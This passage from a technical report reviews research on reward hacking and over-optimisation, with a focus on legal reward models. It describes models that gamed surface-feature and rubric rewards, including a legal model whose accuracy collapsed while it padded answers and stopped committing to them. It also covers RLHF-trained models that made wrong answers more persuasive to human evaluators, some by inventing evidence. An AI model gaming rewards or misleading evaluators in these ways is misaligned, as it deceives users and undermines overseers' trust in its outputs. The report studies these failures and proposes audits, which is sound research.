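
Here *n* is the number of judges and *d* is the difference between a judge's two ranks. The two orders are the same except that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash swap places, as do GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, so the sum of *d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.976. This is good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, although the correlation uses only ranks, so it ignores how small some of the gaps are.

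### The reward models nobody outside can test

None of these results come from the unpublished reward models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use in training. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, as did *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of social biases in reward models. Public documents are unlikely to supply the missing results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

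The Chinese benchmark includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only as prompted judges. Their scores show that Anthropic and OpenAI have judges of at least this quality available, but not whether either company uses such a judge to train on legal questions, gives it reference answers, or combines it with a scalar model that scores answers differently.

Closed models can also share the weaknesses of open ones. Outside law, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 biases, including deference to authority. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an open Skywork reward model were both highly susceptible to several of these biases. A laboratory that pays lawyers to check its preference data may have avoided the problem with hedges and missing elements, while one that relies on hurried annotators may have made it worse. Either could check for the problem by running RewardHackBench on its own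 reward models, and could publish the rates without revealing its training data.

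## Why can optimisation turn a small bias into a large failure?

A reward model can rank most ordinary answers correctly and still steer a policy towards bad ones, because best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning both favour the answers with the highest scores. If a rare kind of answer scores highly for the wrong reason, it will barely affect the results of a test on ordinary pairs of answers, but optimisation can make it common.

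*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one question.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, with a feature the score overrates | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

When two samples from this policy differ, the score ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because they are nearly always the good answer and the mediocre one. Keeping the highest-scoring of four samples raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. But the bad answer scores highest whenever it appears, and it appears in 87% of batches of 100, so keeping the highest-scoring of 100 samples lowers average quality to 0.47. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means training or selecting past the point where a higher score brings higher quality. *Correlated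 Proxies* (2024) similarly defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy loses that correlation under optimisation.

Errors among top-scoring answers therefore matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each error counts when a policy trains with a KL penalty of weight β. If *u* is an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the answer's weight in the result is proportional to *e*^(*u*/β). With β at 0.1, an answer at the top counts 148 times as much as one in the middle.

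One of the errors they analysed reverses the order of the best answers and leaves the rest alone. If it affects the better half, the reward model still ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but strong optimisation leads to an answer of median quality, which is no better on average than a random one. The best scalar reward model on the Chinese legal pairs scored 78%, but a developer can't tell from that figure alone whether training on the model would help. The source of the test answers also matters. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking.

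### One bonus, three kinds of style

A small model shows what decides the outcome. Half of a policy's answers are correct, and each answer's score is

$$r = 0.5\,L + S$$

where *L* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S* is a style term that has nothing to do with correctness. Best-of-*n* sampling then selects one answer.

To reach a high score *t*, a wrong answer needs a style term of *t*, while a correct answer needs only *t* − 0.5. Among answers with that score, the ratio of correct to wrong ones is therefore

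$$\frac{f(t - 0.5)}{f(t)}$$

where *f* is the probability density of the style term. Everything depends on how fast *f* falls in its upper tail, where the winners come from.

With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) style term of standard deviation 1, the density falls proportionally faster at higher scores. The ratio is 2.4 at a score of 2 and 6.5 at a score of 4, so the bonus matters more as selection gets stronger. With an exponential tail of scale 1, the density falls by the same proportion at every step, so the ratio stays at *e*^0.5, or 1.65, and correctness can't rise above 62.2%. The third tail is heavier, with a 1/(1 + *s*)² chance that style exceeds *s*. The ratio approaches 1 because an answer with an enormous style term would have won without the bonus.

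| Samples (*n*) | Gaussian | Exponential | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| 16 | 71% | 62% | 58% |
| 100 | 78% | 62% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 62% | 51% |

The heavy tail looks best at four samples, so a developer who tested only small *n* would pick the one that does worst at larger *n*. Still, correctness never drops below the starting 50% in any column. A style bias that is independent of correctness removes some or all of the benefit of selection, but it doesn't make the chosen answers less correct than they would be without selection.

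Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection in the same way, as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They also show that the good Gaussian result is fragile. It requires the scores of wrong answers to vary no more than those of correct ones. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, selection helps at first and then drives correctness towards zero. The wrong answers catch up after roughly *m* samples, with

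$$\ln m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (*c*) and wrong (*w*) answers. With a gap of 0.5 between the means and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, a standard deviation of 1.1 for wrong answers puts the crossover near 270,000 samples. At 1.2 it is about 23.

Real scores often meet the condition for failure. Yano and colleagues ran six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct answers had the higher mean score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. Something similar could easily happen in law, because an answer with invented cases is not limited to the supporting authority that actually exists.

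### When style takes the answer's place

Style can also cause errors directly by using up space. If we add a length limit to the exponential case, an answer whose style term exceeds 2 has no room for the legal analysis and counts as wrong. About 14% of the samples exceed this threshold, so the share of correct answers starts at 43%.

A correct answer can now score at most 2.5 (a style term of 2 plus the bonus), while a wrong one can score higher. Keeping the higher-scoring of two samples raises correctness to 47%, but keeping the highest-scoring of four lowers it to 40%, which is below the starting rate. Correctness is 12% with 16 samples and practically zero with 100. A Gaussian style term only delays this decline. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples was correct 84% of the time without the length limit, but is correct less than 1% of the time with it.

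*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes that compete for a limited resource, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. If the objective always rises with the attributes it includes, and optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because moving any of the resource from an omitted attribute to an included one raises the score. In a legal answer the resource is length. A reward that includes citations and vocabulary but not the application of law to facts therefore favours cutting the application and using the space for the other two.

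Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that when policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

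A reward model can rank individual answers correctly and still favour a worse policy. Suppose a correct answer with a supporting citation has a true value of 1, a correct answer without one 0.8, and a wrong answer 0. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.5 and 0 ranks them in the right order. A policy that always writes the uncited correct answer has a true value of 0.8 but scores 0.5. A policy that writes the cited correct answer 70% of the time and the wrong answer 30% of the time has a true value of 0.7 and scores 0.7. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the score but lowers the true value, because 30% of the answers are now wrong.

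The definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the harmful change in policy. They also show that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. So the theorem doesn't imply that a legal reward will fail, but it does rule out a general guarantee against hacking. That leaves developers to limit either the policies that training can reach or the amount of optimisation.

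### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of how much optimisation is too much. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored them.

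The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α describes the early gains and β the later damage (this β is not the penalty weight). For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at *e* times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. A larger policy started from a better position but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

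Gao and colleagues separate two causes. One is noise in the proxy, which makes the true gain smaller than the gain in score but, under their assumptions, never turns it into a loss (the Gaussian column in the table above). The other is that optimised answers fall outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. They think the second cause explains most of the fall.

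The experiment leaves out labelling errors, which are an important part of the problem in law. The gold model supplied the labels and also served as the truth, so the labels were right by definition. Gao and colleagues note that real labellers may choose answers that only appear to meet their intent. If lay annotators prefer cited answers, a policy can get better at satisfying them while its answers become less legally correct, and a curve based on their preferences would show only improvement.

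Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted win rates for these methods. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decline for rubric rewards on questions unlike those in training.

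Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of responses that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the ceiling by about 40%.

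In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain closely followed this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern. The pattern held even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But more labels don't remove annotators' shared preference for citations, because that preference isn't random noise.

### Where citations and legalese fit

A reward that only counts citations or legal terms most resembles the case with the length limit. An answer can't be more than fully correct, but the count can keep rising until the answer runs out of space. The policy can also add citations easily, especially by repeating earlier ones. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the reward kept increasing with length beyond what the token limit allowed, and the extra text crowded out the answer.

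Best-of-*n* samples from a fixed policy, so if that policy rarely cites anything, it will seldom produce an answer with thirty citations, however many samples it generates. Reinforcement learning instead shifts the policy's whole distribution, so once-rare answers become typical and the next update starts from there.

It is harder to tell which case fits learned reward models, because their scores don't necessarily rise with every citation. Skywork-Critic, for example, penalised extra citations in scientific answers. The Gaussian case with unequal spreads may fit them better, but no published study seems to have measured the tails of reward scores on legal answers.

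A rubric that mostly lists things to include can have the same problem as the counting formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items, not specifically legal ones, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something. During training, the policy's success on these items rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on items about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though the analysis doesn't establish that the rubrics caused this. A legal rubric with ten points for mentioning authorities and one for avoiding unsupported claims would have a similar imbalance.

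### What a KL penalty can prevent

In theory, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales. When style is independent of correctness, as in the three cases above, the style factor cancels and the odds of a correct answer become *e*^(0.5/β).

With Gaussian style, a penalty weight of 0.5 gives 73% correct answers and a weight of 0.1 gives 99%. With exponential style, correctness approaches 62% as the weight falls towards 1. Below 1, the formula breaks down because the gain from extreme style outgrows the penalty. With heavy-tailed style, it breaks down at every weight.

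*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. If errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with true quality no better than before. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 because of an error. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average score, but it adds only 0.006 to the KL divergence and leaves 99.9% of the answers as they were. Best-of-*n* can't exploit rare errors with so little KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* avoids the severe version of this failure for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential, though not the power law in the table.

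Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both seemed to have thin-tailed scores. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, produced roughly normally distributed scores on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only ones so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by more than 13 units for a gain of under 0.03 points. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main danger with current scalar models, though an unbounded hand-written reward could be different.

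Thin tails didn't prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors depend on quality, whereas their theorem that thin tails are safe assumes the two are independent. In one of their counterexamples, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but has a random error for middling ones. The errors average zero and have thin tails, yet strong selection picks middling answers whose errors happen to inflate their scores, so average quality never rises above the middling range.

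A KL penalty also does little to discourage confident legal prose that the starting model already writes. Always using a style that appears in a quarter of the model's answers adds only 1.4 units of KL divergence, compared with 3.9 for one that appears in 2%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping: it stopped optimisation sooner but didn't give a better true score at the same KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping early can still be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising some imperfect proxy weakly enough improves on the status quo, even where a sufficiently capable optimiser would cause a catastrophe.

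### What a cap can prevent

A cap stops rewarding a feature beyond a set amount. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the failure in their theorem, since no answer can have an enormous score. In the example with the length limit, suppose style earns at most 1 point. A correct answer can then reach 1.5, while a wrong one can reach only 1. With 16 samples, the chosen answer is correct over 98% of the time, compared with 12% without the cap.

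In this example, any cap below 2.5 works because a correct answer can still beat every wrong one. A cap of 3 fails because a wrong answer can still earn more style reward than a correct answer has room for. Sahoo and Shenk capped each feature at three standard deviations from the starting model's average and also used a KL penalty. But the length reward reached its cap at about 308 words, more than fit in 256 tokens, so that cap never took effect.

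The cap also has to apply to the style term, not to the total score. If the total were capped at 2, correct and wrong answers could both reach the maximum, and the 0.5 bonus for correctness would no longer separate them. Even with the style term capped, selection favours correct answers only because of that bonus. If the reward has another bias, optimisation may exploit that one next.

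## What has happened when models were trained on rewards of this kind?

Only one published experiment seems to have trained a legal model purely on surface features and then checked whether its answers were right. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with the counting formula mentioned earlier, and its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The entire drop came from responses that never gave a yes or no, perhaps simply because they reached the length limit first.

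### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Some ask whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, others whether a court has jurisdiction or what a consumer contract allows. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

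where *c* is the number of citations, *l* the number of legal terms and *w* the number of words. The tilde means that each count is in standard deviations from the starting model's average, with the cap described earlier. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right, or on whether there is one.

Sahoo and Shenk trained the model with GRPO on 476 questions, four times over, which took about four hours on one GPU. They then tested it on 320 other questions, 20 from each task.

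| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers with a yes or no in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Share of those that were correct | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Citations became eleven times as common, but they were almost absent before training, and the trained model still averaged fewer than one per answer. The example that Sahoo and Shenk print has none. Asked about a consumer contract, the untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct, while the trained model wrote 203 words about what a severability clause does without answering the question.

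The added length probably caused most of the damage, although it accounted for the smaller part of the gain in reward. The length term was capped at about 308 words, which implies a standard deviation of about 67 words, so the 86 extra words added roughly 0.4 points. The average reward rose by about 1.5 points, from −0.5 early in training to 1.0 in the second half, so most of the gain must have come from citations and legal terms.

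### Refusing to answer or running out of room

The model's answers could be at most 256 tokens long. They averaged 136 tokens at step 5 of training, 250 over the second half, and exactly 256 by the end. Each answer had to end with a yes or no, so any answer that reached the limit was cut off before the yes or no.

In an earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse strategic and said the model had learned that long non-answers score higher. But in their full paper, they accept that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer or may have been cut off, and that their data can't distinguish between the two. Running the trained model again with a larger limit would be an easy way to settle the question, but they leave that to future work.

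The rise in accuracy among completed answers, from 55.6% to 65.7%, is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. The higher figure rests on about 35 answers, of which 23 were right, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. The mix of questions also changed. According to the paper's results by task, 18 of the 35 answers came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. If the untrained model had answered the same mix with its own accuracy on each task, it would have got about 20 right, about three fewer than the trained model. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among completed answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model completed only five.

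The untrained model also scored barely above chance, so it had little legal ability to lose. A model that started at 85% would have been a better test.

Sahoo and Shenk ran the training once, with one model and one set of weights. In that run, 141 answers went from right to wrong or missing, and only four went the other way. This collapse is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. But in another run the model might have gained its reward differently, for example by packing more citations into shorter answers.

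### What the proof establishes

Sahoo and Shenk also argue formally that never committing to an answer is the best response to a reward like theirs. Under their Proposition 3.2, a policy that never commits scores at least as well as any policy whose answers have the same average features, and strictly better than one that sometimes gives short, committed answers.

The proposition's main premise is that the scored features don't depend on whether the model answers. The model can write the same citations, legal terms and number of words with or without "Answer: Yes" at the end. Without a length limit this is nearly true, but then the proposition's "at least as well" is a tie, and a policy that always answers scores just as well.

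Another premise sets the true reward of a missing answer at zero. The proof does not need this premise, because training does not use the true reward.

The strict part compares a long essay with no answer to a bare "Answer: Yes". The essay scores higher only because it is longer. An equally long essay that ended in an answer would score just as high, and a two-word evasion would score as low as a two-word answer. The comparison also fits poorly with the main premise, since it assumes that committed answers are shorter.

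Sahoo and Shenk note that a token limit changes the argument slightly, because the answer line then takes up space that could hold other words. By their formula, though, two words add only about 0.009 points, which would be hard for GRPO to detect among answers that differ by whole citations. Truncation is a simpler explanation, since it requires no incentive to leave the answer out. The proof does show that a reward that ignores whether the model answers gives it no reason to keep answering.

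### Four warning signs that gave little warning

The paper proposes four measures for detecting this kind of failure.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Theater Score | How lawyerly an answer looks, from 0 to 1, based on citations, legal terms and length | 0.982 (0.836 before) |
| Citation Plausibility Rate | The share of an answer's citations that have a possible form, averaged over answers | 0.107 |
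| Goodhart Divergence Metric | The recent correlation between the training reward and the true reward | −0.020 |
| Regret Gap | The rise in training reward beyond what the change in true reward would predict | 1.097 |

The Confidence Theater Score uses the same three features as the reward, and in practice it measures length. One more citation changes the score only as much as 1.6 more words do. The two-word answer about the contract scored 0.445, and the 203-word answer, with no citations or legal terms, scored 0.988. Once training had pushed nearly every answer to the token limit, nearly every answer scored close to 1, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share its structure with the reward it monitors.

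The Citation Plausibility Rate fails for a different reason. Its test for a bare case name requires only that each party's name have at least three letters. The software found 12 case names in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed. *Boxx v. Long* passed five times. "Shoe v. Washington" also passed, and is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, shortened by the software. The average is as low as 0.107 only because answers without a recognisable citation count as zero. The earlier abstract reported that 89.3% of citations were implausible, which is 100% minus 10.7%, but the full paper warns against reading the average this way.

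The other two measures depend on the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 test questions it averaged 0.10 before training (160 right, 128 wrong) and 0.03 afterwards (23 right, 12 wrong). The true reward therefore barely changed, although accuracy fell by 43 points. This scale is defensible for law, where a wrong answer can do more harm than none, but it gives a model that guesses about the same score as one that doesn't answer. As a result, the Regret Gap mostly reflects the rise in the training reward.

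Its calibration also has a problem. Sahoo and Shenk use the first tenth of training to estimate how the two rewards normally move together, but accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% during that period, between steps 15 and 45.

### How much should a correct answer be worth?

The first remedy Sahoo and Shenk discuss is adding the true reward to the formula, multiplied by a weight. If two texts are otherwise identical, any positive weight favours the one that ends in the right answer. But a short correct answer beats a long non-answer only if the weight is above roughly 2, because "Answer: Yes" alone earns about −1.1 from the surface features, while the average answer late in training earned about 1.0.

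That calculation assumes the model knows the answer. If it is right with probability *p*, a committed answer has an expected true reward of 2*p* − 1, so the weight has to exceed

$$\frac{2.1}{2p - 1}$$

The threshold weight is 2.6 for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 19 for one that is right 55.6% of the time, as Qwen3-8B was before training. In principle, a weight of about 0.08 would be enough to make the less accurate model end a long answer slightly earlier and leave room for a yes or no. Developers who want short, correct answers therefore need to give correctness a much larger weight than those who only want an answer somewhere in the response.

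Sahoo and Shenk also suggest a penalty of at least 0.5 for a missing answer. The penalty requires no answer key, but it doesn't distinguish a guess from a reasoned answer. They suggest three other changes: asking for the answer first, capping the length reward below the token limit, and counting only citations that a case-law database confirms. They didn't train a model with any of these changes.

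### When people supply the feedback

Sahoo and Shenk wrote their reward by hand and left correctness out, so their result can't show what would happen with a reward model trained on preferences, which usually gives correct answers at least some credit. The best-known test of that kind of reward is outside law. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results.

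In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers used two learned reward models, one trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

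| Reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the answers had become more convincing while still being wrong. Wen and colleagues also trained control models on true correctness, and these improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

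Wen and colleagues observed a problem similar to fake citations. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but people found it more persuasive after training, whereas before it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example that Wen and colleagues class as fabricated, the trained model defended a wrong answer with economic statistics attributed to named researchers. The reader agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

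### A flaw that resembles the legal problem

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the study's code and found serious problems with the training for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

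They then repaired the version with general preferences by switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story, and having the policy produce an argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but that didn't happen here. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't by itself reproduce the original failure. Chandna and colleagues attribute the failure entirely to missing information, which is more than this run supports.

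The critique doesn't undermine all of Wen and colleagues' study. It didn't repeat the work with human evaluators or retrain the version based on judgments of arguments, and it found less severe truncation in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problems. The people in the study did accept more wrong answers, but it is now doubtful that ordinary training on human preferences would have this effect on a reading task.

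The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to law in one respect, because a scalar reward model also scores legal answers without looking up the statute behind them. The comparison is imperfect, since a reward model may have learned some of the law, whereas the one in the experiment had no access to the story. Wen and colleagues told their critics that a reward model without the full text reflects how people judge in practice, but that is a weak defence for a reading test, where the story is easy to supply. The repaired run is encouraging, because it suggests that a reward model with access to the source can steer a policy towards correct answers.

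### Newer results from mathematics and medicine

In a more recent study from Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and provided the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose from just under 67% to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. Missing information can't explain the result, because the judge was given the whole question and the whole visible solution.

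So a weak judge was useful for a while. But developers of legal models usually have no answer key, so they see only the rising reward and can't easily tell when to stop training.

In medicine, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a failure similar to the one Sahoo and Shenk reported, but a token limit does not explain it. The reward was a weighted sum over a rubric. Training Qwen3-4B raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern held in all three training runs.

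The trained model's answers were four times as long, but far below the limit of 8,192 tokens. It often put the crucial advice deep in the answer. In one case, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. But cutting answers by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the cause. The paper attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing the key decision by collecting easier points. A legal rubric that adds up points for authorities, definitions and procedural background would also let a model make up for missing the deadline that decides the case.

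*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how far such a score can diverge from overall quality. After training on medical questions, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, and they rated the trained model 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale.

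Language models graded the answers in both medical studies, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The decline also doesn't occur in every subject. When the judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared responses to writing tasks without using a rubric, they almost always preferred the trained model's.

### A legal model trained on AI feedback

In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning on Indian Supreme Court cases. Their model, based on Llama-2-7B, predicted whether the court would accept an appeal and explained why. They first trained it on existing examples, then applied PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the predicted verdict correct and 0 otherwise. For a second task, summarising judgments, the reward measured overlap with an expert's summary.

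Reinforcement learning made the results worse. For the explanations, ROUGE-1, the share of a reference text's words that the model reproduced, was 0.50 after supervised training and 0.19 for the PPO model. For the summaries, it was 0.47 for the original model, 0.44 after supervised training and 0.41 after PPO. Nigam and colleagues also found invented precedents and legal principles, and described some answers as imitating the style of the training material without its substance.

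The verdict reward gave no credit for style or citations, so the design doesn't support counting this as another case of a reward for legal form going wrong. The reward also ignored the explanation, so it didn't discourage invented precedents as long as the verdict was right. The scores measure resemblance to a reference text, not legal correctness, and the paper doesn't count invented precedents before and after PPO.

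Poor training could also explain the result. The model went through the data only once, and Nigam and colleagues list badly chosen settings among the possible causes. Their paper also describes PPO as minimising an expression that the standard method maximises. This is probably an error in the paper, but if the code also minimised the expression, training would have made rewarded answers less likely.

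### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have optimised a policy against a reward model trained on legal preferences, continued well past the early gains, and had lawyers grade the answers throughout. Sahoo and Shenk optimised hard, but their reward was a formula rather than a learned model. Cai and colleagues used learned legal reward models, but tested each policy only on the dimension its own reward model covered. Wen and colleagues had people grade the answers, but did not use legal questions.

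Such an experiment would need a policy that starts well above chance, a token limit that its answers don't reach, and several training runs. Lawyers would check the law and the citations separately, with the sources at hand and without knowing which version wrote each answer. Training a second policy the same way, but with a reward model that can read the cited sources, would show whether that access changes the results.

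The main obstacle is probably the cost of having lawyers grade the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% correct, the researchers would need about 360 graded answers at each of the two points they compare. Measuring five points along one training run would take about 1,800 graded answers. Using the same questions at each point would reduce that number somewhat, but additional runs and the second policy would multiply it.

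## How can a legal reward model be audited?

The simplest audit tests a reward model for a suspected bias, such as overrating formal legal wording, using answers that lawyers write for the test.

### Four answers to one question

For each question, the lawyers prepare a correct and a wrong answer, each in a plain and a lawyerly version. Here is a constructed set for the tenant:

| | Plain | Lawyerly |
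|---|---|---|
| Correct | Your landlord had 21 days after you moved out to return the deposit or itemize any deductions. | The lessor had 21 days following the lessee's departure to remit the deposit or itemize any deductions. |
| Wrong | Your landlord had 60 days after you moved out to return the deposit or itemize any deductions. | The lessor had 60 days following the lessee's departure to remit the deposit or itemize any deductions. |

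All four answers have 17 words. Those in the same column differ only in the number of days, and those in the same row differ only in wording.

To build a set, a lawyer picks a question with a settled answer in one jurisdiction on a fixed date, writes the correct answer in plain language and checks it against the statute. The lawyer then changes one legal point to create a wrong answer, and makes the same wording changes to both answers to create formal versions. A second lawyer, who doesn't know which answers are meant to be correct, marks each one right or wrong and checks that the formal wording hasn't changed the meaning. Finally, someone counts the tokens in each answer with the reward model's tokenizer, because answers with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

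Citations need a separate test because, if all four answers cited section 1950.5, changing 21 to 60 would make the answer wrong and the citation misgrounded at the same time. The three-version comparison described earlier (no citation, a supporting one, an unsupportive one) avoids this. Scoring a second plain paraphrase of each plain answer also helps, because it shows how much the score changes with wording alone.

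Suppose the average scores over many such questions are these:

| | Plain | Lawyerly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Getting the law right adds 0.9 to a plain answer and 0.6 to a lawyerly one, or 0.75 on average. Lawyerly wording adds 0.7 to a correct answer and 1.0 to a wrong one, or 0.85 on average. With *C* and *W* for correct and wrong, and *P* and *L* for plain and lawyerly, the difference between the two averages is

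$$\frac{(r_{CP} - r_{WP}) + (r_{CL} - r_{WL})}{2} - \frac{(r_{CL} - r_{CP}) + (r_{WL} - r_{WP})}{2} = r_{CP} - r_{WL}$$

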